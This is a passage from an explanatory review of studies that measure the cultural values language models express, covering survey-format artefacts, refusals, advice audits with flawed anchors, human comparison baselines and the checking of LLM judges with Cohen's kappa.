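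*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. It reversed the order of the options, and separately changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text. The average answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that. This comparison bears more directly on whose values a model expresses than the NSR does, because it compares the noise with real differences between populations.

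The standard remedy is to reverse the order of the options in half the runs. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) found that this can hide the problem. The study gave nine recent models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two options, A and B. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with the options in one order and in all 20 with the order reversed. It chose the same letter regardless of which option the letter stood for, so the combined result was an even split, the same result a model with balanced views would produce. On all 18 dilemmas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly chose the same letter in both orders.

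When Won and colleagues let the models reason first, both gave the same letter in both orders of the options on only 22% of the dilemmas. The researchers want every study of this kind to report that rate. The same thing could happen on a survey scale, where a model that always chose the last option would average out at the midpoint across both orders, and its score could be mistaken for a moderate country's.

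### Forcing a choice

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made an early case against research that tells models to reply with a single digit, an instruction people seeking advice don't usually give. They used the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions and has no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier papers they reviewed had pressed the model to choose. Without that pressure, the highest rate of usable answers among their ten models was 75.8%, and three of the four GPT models gave none. Of 100 unusable answers they read, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were outright refusals.

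They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority position on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had encouraged agreement. Both models are now obsolete, but other models may also tend to agree. According to Didenko and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires in which some items describe a trait and others describe its opposite. People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other as well (0.61 to 0.81).

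Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons for 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose the neutral option every time on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues concluded that such preferences are largely a product of the format.

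That conclusion probably goes too far. "No preference" is the safe answer to a question about whose life is worth more, and a model that gives it might still treat the countries differently elsewhere. The student with a place at medical school has to either accept or decline it. A preference that appears only when a model has to choose might still affect the advice she gets, but researchers would have to test the advice to find out.

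### Refusal

When a model refuses an item, there is no good way to fill the gap. Nguyen and Ahmad's map is missing both AceGPT-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Llama refused the items on homosexuality and abortion with all 30 introductions. Both models' refusals were partly random. With the temperature raised to 1, Llama rated homosexuality in 3 of 10 runs and AceGPT answered the national pride item in 5 of 10.

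Counting a refusal as zero variation would make models that refuse look perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT the midpoint of the national pride scale as an illustration. That put it near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and not close to any Middle Eastern country, but they don't treat this as a real position because one of the ten answers is invented.

Rewording an item so that a model will answer it can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused the survey's own question, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded item was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95, but AceGPT began refusing again.

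Models also tend to refuse the contested questions about sex, abortion and nation, which are among those that best distinguish one country from another. The map therefore leaves out the most cautious models, and nobody knows where they would have been on it. The form of the question also seems to affect how often models refuse. In Didenko and colleagues' scenarios, where a model has to choose between two reasonable courses of action, only 51 of 148,500 English answers were explicit refusals.

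### Whether the answers fit together

A model's answers may be consistent and still not match the outlook of any real population. People's values are correlated. For example, those who want religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each run of the questionnaire as one respondent and calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated. The resulting patterns for any two countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95, while those for models and countries differed by about 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral model that came so close to American averages did not reproduce how Americans differ from one another. It had a difference of 1.62, and its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's are.

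Khan and colleagues asked whether resembling a culture on some dimensions predicts resembling it on others, which they call extrapolability. They had models fill in Hofstede's questionnaire as residents of 65 countries, grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the originals little better than chance. A model's resemblance to Swedes on individualism, for example, is therefore little evidence that it resembles them on the other five dimensions. The human data showed the same pattern, so the problem lies more with Hofstede's scheme than with the models.

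They also tested steerability, or how well persona prompts work, by comparing the answers of models given such prompts with those of people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised on half the questions cut this ratio to 1.94. Some of the gap is probably because models answer more uniformly than populations do.

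### Direction or coordinates

Claims about a model's nearest country are the hardest to defend. In Tao and colleagues' study, the nearest country was sometimes only about 0.2 units away, but a change of tone can move a model ten times as far. Models don't consistently fall on one side of the secular axis either. Of the ten that Nguyen and Ahmad placed, six scored above zero and four below, with scores from −1.72 to 3.96.

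The lean towards self-expression is much more robust. Mistral-7B scored 3.66 on that axis, so it would still have scored 1.25 if its whole 2.41-unit shift had been towards survival. The result is less secure for Gemma2-2B (0.88) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.28). A preference for the last answer option is unlikely to explain the lean, though all the models might share some other quirk that does. On the map's items, that preference would produce answers of being unhappy, distrustful and unwilling ever to sign a petition, which all count towards survival. It would clearly favour self-expression only on the homosexuality item, where the last option is "always justifiable".

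The strength of the lean depends on what the researcher asks the model to do. In Didenko and colleagues' scenarios, models chose the more emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, 67% when giving advice and 57% when acting for a user. The models' ranking also changed between roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always first or second, but another model rose from 19th to 4th on the axis from obedience to emancipation.

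These percentages can't be compared with any country's, because no people answered the scenarios. They may also be too high, since the counted option was usually listed second and the researchers never reversed the order in the main test. But a constant preference for the second option would raise all three percentages, so it wouldn't by itself explain the gaps between them. The student's request for advice also differs from most survey questions, which call for judgements.

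## Studies that ask models for advice

The most direct way to find out what a model would tell the student is to send it her message and read the reply. Researchers do this on a larger scale in an advice audit. They write a set of personal dilemmas, send them to one or more models and score the values expressed in the free-text advice. This tests something much closer to what users get than asking a model to rate divorce from 1 to 10, because users ask for advice on decisions such as whether to leave their husbands.

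Models also refuse these requests far less often than survey items. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, got no refusals in 840 requests. Jeripity Venkata also argues for audits on the grounds that a model can recognise a values questionnaire as a test and answer accordingly, and that a personal dilemma eliminates this problem. "Eliminates" is too strong, because a tidy paragraph about an arranged marriage that ends with "What should I do?" also looks quite a lot like a test.

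The extra realism makes measurement harder. Advice is several paragraphs of prose instead of a number, and no national survey has asked people what they would advise in these dilemmas. The researcher therefore needs a judge to score the advice and an anchor, which is a figure from human data to compare the score with. A poor judge or anchor can make the results show a cultural gap that isn't in the advice.

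Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, prepared 50 scenarios for each of five Hofstede dimensions. To keep scoring simple, they told five models, including GPT-4o, to pick one of two options. In one scenario, a medicine protects the asker's vulnerable family from infection but makes the asker miserable, and taking it counts as the collectivist choice. The study covered 36 countries. The models picked individualist options more often for more individualist countries, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.46). The results provide little evidence about how models advise users who mention where they live, because the prompts told the model to imagine that it, rather than the user, came from the country.

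Invented scenarios can also leave out the details that people put in real requests. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, instead used 600 questions from a public forum on interpersonal problems, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. They scored the advice for qualities such as directness and attention to other people's feelings. They also had the models choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and taking a less direct route. None of these measures individualism, because the student could confront her father either for her own independence or to keep the family together.

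### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata's audit does measure individualism, and it reports a striking result. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in early 2026, with no system prompt and at temperature zero. One of its ten dilemmas is close to the student's own, a little further on: someone in the second year of a degree is failing it, having never wanted it, and the parents have borrowed to pay for it. The others concern:

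- a wife whose husband expects her to stop working
- an arranged match with no emotional connection
- an unhappy marriage with young children
- an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents
- therapy that the family considers shameful
- a religious event that clashes with a career opportunity
- a manager's bad decision
- a doubtful prescription
- a relative who is doing serious harm

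The models received each dilemma in up to four versions, to separate the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of a country label such as "I am from India."

| Condition | Language | Country label | Countries | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | English | No | United States only | 4.23 |
| C2 | Local | No | The other nine | 3.94 |
| C3 | Local | Yes | The other nine | 3.74 |
| C4 | English | Yes | The other nine | 3.71 |

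Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the answer's score is the average of the two. Jeripity Venkata then matched each dilemma to a WVS item and subtracted the country's anchor on that item from the score. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than one would predict from the survey.

The average gap was +0.76. It was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89), and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85. Japan had the only negative gap, at −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

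Few of the 840 answers show a model's default. In 540, the user named a country, and in another 240 the prompt was in a language such as Hindi or Korean, which is a strong hint of the country. Only 60 came from English prompts that named no country, half for the United States and half for Nigeria, where English is also the local language.

The significance test behind the +0.76 is flawed, though this is a much smaller problem than the anchors. The test treats all 840 answers as independent, although they come from just ten dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata calls this conservative, but it overstates the certainty. A second analysis, which allows for similar answers within a dilemma or country, weakens the evidence without overturning it.

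### Checking the anchors

Jeripity Venkata describes the conversion of a country's average answer $x$ to an anchor $a$ as follows:

$$a = 1 + 4 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are supposed to be the two ends of the item's answer scale. A country that averages 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 would get 1 + 4 × 2/3 = 3.67. A country would get exactly 1.00 or 5.00 only if every respondent chose the same extreme answer.

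Seven of the fifty published anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. Japan's anchor on the importance of religion is 5.00, which would mean that no Japanese respondent gave religion any importance. Jeripity Venkata says that these averages lie at the floor or ceiling of the scale, but that is not believable for a national sample. More likely, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ were the lowest and highest averages among some group of countries. The rescaling would then stretch averages that ran only from 2.0 to 2.4 on an item across the whole range from 1 to 5. An anchor of 1.00 would mean "lowest in the group", while a judge's 1 means "strongly collectivist", so the difference between the two scores would mean little.

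The paper's worked example doesn't match its table either. It gives India's anchor for the wife's career as 2.08, but the table has 1.00, and 2.08 is the average of India's anchors on all five items. The error is probably only in the text, since the published country gaps follow from the table.

A more serious discrepancy concerns the survey questions themselves. The item numbers in the paper mostly belong to different questions in the official Wave 7 questionnaire from the World Values Survey:

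| Item | Topic according to Jeripity Venkata | Question in the official questionnaire | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important is religion in your life? | Therapy, religious event |
| Q31 | Obedience | Do men make better business executives than women? | Job abroad, harmful relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Would greater respect for authority be a good thing? | Arranged match, unhappy marriage |
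| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence do you have in the government? | Unwanted degree, manager, doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence do you have in universities? | Wife's career |

Only Q6 fits. The anchors could still be sound if Jeripity Venkata used the right questions and misnumbered them, but that looks unlikely for the obedience question. In the King's College London figures, Japanese and Chinese respondents named obedience as an especially important quality in children far less often than Americans did. Anchors drawn from that question would make Japan and China more individualist than the United States, but the published table has them as less individualist, with Japan at 3.82, China at 3.08 and the United States at 4.65.

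The anchors account for most of the differences between countries. The table below sets them beside the average scores of the advice itself, with each country's conditions combined (some gaps are 0.01 off because of rounding):

| Country | Advice | Anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.49 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
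| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Chinese and Japanese users got advice with almost the same score, yet their gaps have opposite signs. If the models had given everyone advice that scored 3.81, the average of all 840 answers, Nigeria would still have a gap of +1.76 and Japan one of −0.30. India, which the abstract names with Nigeria as having the largest gap, comes fifth, and it received by far the most collectivist advice. The gaps for the United States (+0.65) and Germany (+0.68) are not far below the overall average, so even if we accept the measure, it doesn't show that the models fit Western users and fail the rest.

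Japan's negative gap was hard to avoid because its anchor is 5.00, the maximum score, on four of the ten dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata checked the result by leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, and the gap widened to −0.48. But that check still included two of the dilemmas with anchors of 5.00.

### What is left without them

The scores themselves don't depend on the anchors. English prompts with no country label produced advice that averaged about 4.2, well above the balanced score of 3. But the dilemmas push the models towards individualist advice, so this average isn't clear evidence of an individualist default.

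Most of the dilemmas make the asker's preference clear, although Jeripity Venkata describes them as symmetric. The student who hates their degree feels suffocated and wants to leave. The wife does not want to give up her career. The person whose family objects to therapy has been ill for almost a year, has a doctor's recommendation and feels a genuine need for help. In each case, siding with the asker counts as individualism. A fairer test would include the same conflicts from the other side, such as a message from the parents who took out the loans, or from a student who wants to stay in medicine to support her family while her friends urge her to quit. If a model supported those askers just as readily, its default would be to support whoever is writing.

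Differences between the dilemmas fit this explanation at least as well as they fit individualism. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives average scores of about 4.3 for the wife's career and 4.2 for the arranged match, but only 3.2 for the religious event, where the asker never says which choice they would prefer. Jeripity Venkata interprets the manager dilemma's negative gap (−0.26) as deference to authority at work, but its average score of 3.1 is balanced. The gap is negative only because of the anchor, which seems to come from a question about confidence in the government. In this dilemma, objecting openly could also seriously damage the asker's career, so cautious advice may just be prudent.

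Both judges also scored autonomy and family orientation separately, but Jeripity Venkata analysed only DeepSeek-V3's scores because Llama's clustered around neutral. Autonomy averaged almost 4.6 and family orientation 2.77. We can't tell from the family score whether the models play down family duty or lean slightly collectivist. Jeripity Venkata takes it to mean that they play down family duty, but the only scale in the judge's instructions ran from 1 for collectivist to 5 for individualist, and on that scale 2.77 is slightly collectivist.

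The instructions also told the judges which country the person came from, but did not include the dilemma. A judge might give the same advice a lower score for an Indian than for an American. Nigeria allows a partial check because its unlabelled English prompts were identical to the American ones. The advice scored 4.17 when the judges were told the person was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the person was American. Knowing the country made little difference in this case, but it could have mattered more for India or Japan.

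These objections apply least to the effect of adding a country label. When the Nigerian prompts included the sentence "I am from Nigeria," the average score fell from 4.17 to 3.77. Both versions were in the same language, and the judges had the same information about the country. Across all nine countries, adding the label to a prompt in the local language lowered the average score by 0.20. The score fell in seven countries, most in Mexico (0.53), China (0.45) and Nigeria (0.40), and rose slightly in Germany and Brazil.

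Language had a smaller effect. With the country stated in both versions, Claude's advice scored 0.14 lower in the local language than in English, while Gemini's scored 0.14 higher. GPT-5.4's difference of 0.09 was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes from this that language does not affect GPT-5.4's advice, but the estimate is not very different from Gemini's.

A weaker version of the claim about Japan is also plausible. English prompts averaged 3.50 with a Japanese label and about 4.2 without one. Kharchenko and colleagues had already found that models favoured collectivist choices for Japan and individualist ones for the United States, although the two countries have similar individualism scores. Japanese respondents are less likely than Americans to agree that people have a duty to care for ageing parents. When advising the eldest child with a job offer abroad, the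 models may well be adjusting in the wrong direction.

### Survey answers and advice from the same model

Pourdavood avoided mismatched items by having the judge score the response to each of the 55 requests for advice on the scale of the matching WVS question. The study used questions on which countries differ most, in six areas: moral judgements, gender and family, religion, tolerance, politics and the economy. The results therefore describe Claude Sonnet 4 on divisive subjects, and it may be less distinctive on others.

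The study's two best-known findings come from the survey version, not from the advice. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the average answers in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those in Libya (0.28). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77. The order near the top is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Germany runs from 0.77 to 0.92. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, gave very similar answers.

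Claude's answers also fell outside the range of all 90 countries' averages on 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers. Pourdavood describes these as positions "that no human population holds", which overstates how unusual they are. Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, while the highest national average was 9.02. As on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a model that always gives the most extreme answer will be more extreme than the average of any country where even one respondent answers differently. Some people in the country that averaged 9.02 must also have answered 10, because the average could not otherwise exceed 9.

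This is even clearer in a question about neighbours, where respondents name the groups they would not like to have living next door. The item on drug addicts is coded 1 if the respondent mentions them and 2 if not. Claude's answer was 2, and the highest national average was 1.64. In that country, 64% of people gave the same answer as Claude, yet the item is one of the 31.

Some of Claude's other answers are harder to explain as an effect of averaging. On a ten-point question about income equality, Claude answered 2, which isn't the end of the scale but is still well below the lowest national average, 4.37. Perhaps few people share Claude's whole set of answers, too, but national averages can't show how many do.

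Claude's advice may be more moderate than its survey answers. Pourdavood's judge never scored the advice above 9 on a ten-point scale, but the judge was also a Claude model and may just avoid extreme scores.

Most of the advice favoured a particular view. In 61% of the 715 answers, Claude presented several views and leaned towards one, and in another 30% it made a clear recommendation. It left the matter to the user's own values or cultural context in only 3.5%. Its directness varied widely by subject, with clear recommendations in 80% of answers about gender and family but only 13% of those about contested moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

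### When the user names a country

Pourdavood also added an opening sentence to every request, such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt," naming each of twelve countries in turn. The advice hardly changed. The average effect was 0.108 standard deviations, where 0.2 is the usual threshold for a small effect, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. Eleven of the countries had survey data, giving 545 country-item pairs. The judge's score changed in 138 of them (25%), moving towards the country's own average in 83 and away from it in 55.

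The excess of 28 pairs is about 5% of the total. Even that figure is uncertain, because Claude answered each version only once, at a temperature of 1. Some of the 138 changes would probably have happened even if Pourdavood had sent the same prompt twice.

On the face of it, this contradicts Jeripity Venkata's result that stating a country has a large effect on all three models. The studies differ in several ways:

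| | Jeripity Venkata | Pourdavood |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Wording of the label | "I am from Nigeria" | "I'm writing to you from Nigeria" |
| Subjects | Ten dilemmas, mostly about family, marriage and work | 55 requests, including politics, religion and the economy |
| Scale | Collectivist to individualist, 1 to 5 | The matching WVS item's own scale |
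| Information for the judge | The country and the advice | The WVS question and the advice |
| Effect of the label | Average score fell by 0.20 in the local language and by 0.40 for Nigeria in English | 25% of scores changed, 60% of these towards local values |

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Jeripity Venkata's large effects come from comparing labelled English prompts for nine countries with unlabelled prompts for the United States alone, so they combine the label's effect with that of every other difference, including what the judges knew. Adding only the label changed the score by 0.20, about a quarter of a standard deviation if DeepSeek-V3's scores are typical. Claude is also the only model family in both studies, and it had the weakest response to the label in Jeripity Venkata's. Its estimated effect was −0.55 standard deviations (confidence interval −1.35 to 0.13), so the data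 are compatible with no effect. Gemini's was −1.21, and its interval excludes zero.

Pourdavood's average may also understate how much the advice changed. A high number is the liberal answer on some WVS items and the conservative answer on others. If the items kept their original directions, as the published examples do, a uniform shift towards conservative advice would raise some scores and lower others, and these changes would partly cancel out. The count of changed scores avoids this problem, but it can miss a modest change of emphasis because the score on a two-option item, such as the one about neighbours, changes only when the advice switches sides.

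The choice of topics probably matters too. There is little reason for where the user lives to affect advice about whether a military takeover can ever be justified, but more reason for it to affect advice about leaving ageing parents. The judges' knowledge of the country could have exaggerated the effect Jeripity Venkata found in some comparisons, but it can't explain the drop of 0.40 for Nigeria, because the judges knew the country in both cases.

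The two studies suggest that a bare country label has a modest effect on advice about family and personal obligations, and that the effect varies by model and is probably among the smallest for Claude. Neither study recorded which option the model told the user to take, so they don't show whether a label changes the recommendation. If a model told a Nigerian student to leave the unwanted degree but added two paragraphs on how to honour her parents' sacrifice, a judge might well give that answer a lower score for individualism, even though the recommendation was the same.

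Pourdavood claims to separate style from substance, and concludes that Claude adjusts its rhetoric, but not its values, to the user's country. The evidence that it adjusts its rhetoric is thin. The proportions of clear, balanced and deferential answers were much the same for every country, and Claude was not noticeably more deferential to users in Egypt or Nigeria than to those in Sweden.

Style and substance are easier to separate in financial advice because recommended portfolios can be compared directly. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the German finance institute SAFE, put the same investment problem to leading models for 21 countries, each in its own language. The recommendations depended on the model and hardly at all on the household's country, even though the explanations referred to local conditions. The models also failed to take a household's assets and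 debts into account when the prompt stated them.

The two advice audits could not test for this pattern, in which answers sound local but recommend the same thing everywhere. Advice about parents may not work the same way, because the prompts in the SAFE study signalled the country through language, and the models could draw on a large stock of standard retail investment advice. Uniformity also means something different for investments. Recommending one portfolio to everyone is a practical error if circumstances differ between countries, while people disagree about whether a daughter's freedom to choose her career should depend on where she lives.

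A country label is also a poor substitute for a real user from that country, who may describe the problem differently. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 recommended different shares of equities to men and women. Two-thirds of the gap arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and one-third came from attaching a gender label to otherwise identical prompts. Nobody has made the same calculation for nationality. If the proportions were similar, audits that add one sentence to a fixed dilemma would miss most of the variation in the advice people receive.

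### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (2025) examines conversations that users wrote themselves. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on fact. They used Claude to label the values in each conversation, counting any consideration of what is good or important that seemed to shape the response. This produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were "helpfulness" (in 23% of conversations), "professionalism" (23%) and "transparency" (17%). These describe how an assistant works and would be hard to place on a map of cultures.

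"Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared much more often in relationship advice than in other conversations. Emphasizing boundaries fits the individualist lean that the audits report, because it treats family members as separate people with separate claims. But the comparison is with other tasks, such as writing code or marketing copy, not with human advice. A counsellor in Lagos might also talk about boundaries more than a programmer does, so the difference could come from the topic rather than from a cultural default.

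The conversations also suggest that Claude often follows the asker's lead. It supported the values that users expressed in about 43% of the conversations and resisted them in 5%. In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges where the user displayed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Someone who starts by saying they want to escape a family obligation would therefore tend to get sympathetic advice, whatever Claude's default. But in conversations about mental health and relationships, Claude was more likely than usual to acknowledge the user's concern and then redirect them towards another way of looking at it.

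Huang and colleagues do not break down their results by country. Their method would also make comparing countries difficult, because it reduces every value to a short English phrase, and "respect" could mean equality between spouses or obedience to a father. "Filial piety", the duty that children owe their parents, is among the thousands of rare labels, most of which each made up less than 0.04% of the total. That might mean Claude seldom appeals to it, or that few users that week asked about anything it applied to.

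## Which human answers advice should be compared with, and who scores it

Whether Claude's advice looks skewed, for example because it brings up filial piety too rarely, depends on which human answers it is compared with. Jeripity Venkata and Pourdavood both compared advice with national survey averages. They could instead have used the full spread of a country's survey answers, the advice people there give one another, or the answers users prefer.

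Researchers often use national averages because they already exist for about 90 countries. But these averages measure people's own attitudes, so they would be indirect evidence about advice even without the anchor problems in Jeripity Venkata's audit. For example, a man who thinks children must care for their parents may still urge his niece to take a job abroad.

### Two populations with the same average

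As on the Inglehart–Welzel map, an average also hides how much people disagree. Suppose two populations rate the statement "A mother should give up her job if her husband's family asks her to" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Population B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If the answers in populations A and B both average 3, a model that always answers 3 matches both averages exactly, even if nobody in population B gave that answer. Comparing whole distributions would show that the model's answers don't match B's.

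Some researchers compare a model with individual respondents instead, but this doesn't necessarily help. One such measure, soft accuracy, takes the model's answer $y_m$ and a respondent's answer $y_h$ on a scale with $k$ options:

$$S = 1 - \frac{|y_m - y_h|}{k - 1}$$

In population B, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.5. A model that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half reproduces the population's distribution exactly, but it also scores 0.5 if it can't predict which respondent gave which answer. The measure rewards always giving the majority answer. If 60% of people answered 5 and 40% answered 1, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.60, while one that reproduced the split would score only 0.52.

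In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then had the models answer 31 items as other respondents from those countries, each described by region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Training raised every model's soft accuracy, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but also made the answers much more uniform. The models' answers covered 2.1 to 2.7 different options on average before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards, compared with 3.6 for people's answers. Nine of the twelve trained versions picked the most common human answer more often than people did.

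The trained models didn't always settle on the majority's answer. When the question was how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all of them chose "do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat". Zhang, Xu and Zhang interpret this as falling back on an option close to most of the others, but always choosing "trust somewhat" would have scored higher.

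The main diversity score measures how much answers differ between personas from different countries. It is 37.9 for people, and for the models it fell from 17.5–31.2 before training to 0.5–10.6 after. The drop shows that the models' answers became more alike across countries, but the score doesn't measure disagreement within a country. If a model's answers cover barely more than one option, though, it must have lost that disagreement too.

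The full distribution of human answers is the right target for a model that stands in for a population, for example in a simulated opinion poll, but it is a strange target for an adviser. If 70% of people in the medical student's country would tell her to accept the place, a model could match them by giving that advice to a random 70% of the students who ask. The advice she gets should depend on her own situation, which neither the average nor the spread of answers describes.

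### The advice people give

A closer comparison is with people who have answered the same letters. Tavakoli (2013), in *Content and Style of Advice in Iran and Canada*, gave ten real requests for help to 36 students in Tehran and 27 in Ottawa. Five came from young Iranians who had written to a television programme and five from online advice columns. They concerned parents, friends, siblings, partners and a fiancé's parents. Tavakoli sorted each piece of advice by what it told the writer to do:

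| Advice | Iranian students | Canadian students |
|---|---|---|
| Change the situation to suit yourself | 39.9% | 73.6% |
| Change yourself to suit the situation | 37.2% | 13.7% |
| Tolerate the situation | 18.5% | 2.7% |
| Seek further advice | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Compromise | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The difference is large and fits the usual picture of individualist Canada and collectivist Iran. But changing the situation was also the largest single category among the Iranians, so an adviser who told every Iranian to put up with things would be following a stereotype. Changing the situation is also a broad category that includes both moving out of the parents' home and talking to them to change their minds. The calm conversation that one adviser recommended to the medical student and helping her leave home would both count.

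Tavakoli also concluded that the Iranians were more directive, because they offered fewer pieces of advice than the Canadians (33.7 across the ten letters, versus 39.1) and fewer kinds. That is a doubtful measure of directiveness, and the Iranians may have offered less advice because they wrote by hand while the Canadians typed. The samples were also small, mostly female and drawn from one university in each country, so older Iranians, for example, might have answered quite differently.

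Still, this design avoids the mismatch between survey items and dilemmas. A researcher could send a model the same letters and sort its advice into the same categories. This would show whose advice the model's advice resembles, but not whether the letter writers would have welcomed it.

### The answers users prefer

To find out what askers want, researchers can show them several answers and record which they like. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) with 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated up to four answers to each opening message. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects.

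The models' ranking depended on who was rating. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven in Asia. This is weak evidence about values, because rankings from as few as 100 people were noisy, and refusals and formatting also affected the ratings. Disagreement within countries was clearer, since even the model Americans chose most often was their favourite in only 45% of the comparisons that included it.

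Kirk and colleagues also asked participants beforehand what they wanted from a model. Those answers correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring one response to another. A survey of general attitudes may predict reactions to advice even less well, since its questions are not about models.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested that link directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short answers to each. For most requests, two answers were at opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

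People within each of the five countries differed a good deal, but the countries looked much alike, even on the axes that separate them in the WVS. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect this is because the requests were ordinary and unpolitical, and many, such as one for a travel headline, had little to do with family. Country might matter more for the medical student. But if the pattern extends to personal advice, a national anchor will be a poor guide to what most individuals want, however accurately researchers calculate it.

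In English, nearly all the answers from the 21 models tested fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's preference scores. The method probably exaggerates this difference between models and people. An LLM judge had to decide whether each answer was more or less secular than the balanced one, so a slight lean counted as much as a strong one. Each person's score rested on roughly seven choices per axis, so the scores would have varied somewhat even if people had chosen at random. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone preferred Llama's default answer. These flaws don't explain why the models all leaned in the same direction.

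Preferences also depend on which answers are available. A grieving person who would like a religious answer can't choose one if every model gives a secular one. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. When they asked for four responses "that represent diverse values", this rose to 60%.

They used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much they disagreed. The dataset is the best available source on what users prefer, but it includes no country in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

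### Checking an LLM judge

Few researchers can afford to have people read thousands of pages of advice, so most use an LLM judge. To check the judge, they have people score a sample of the same answers and measure how well those scores agree with the judge's.

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Suppose a human and a judge each label 90 of 100 answers "individualist". If they had labelled them at random, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

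$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If they actually agree on 84 answers, kappa is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings on a scale are close but not identical.

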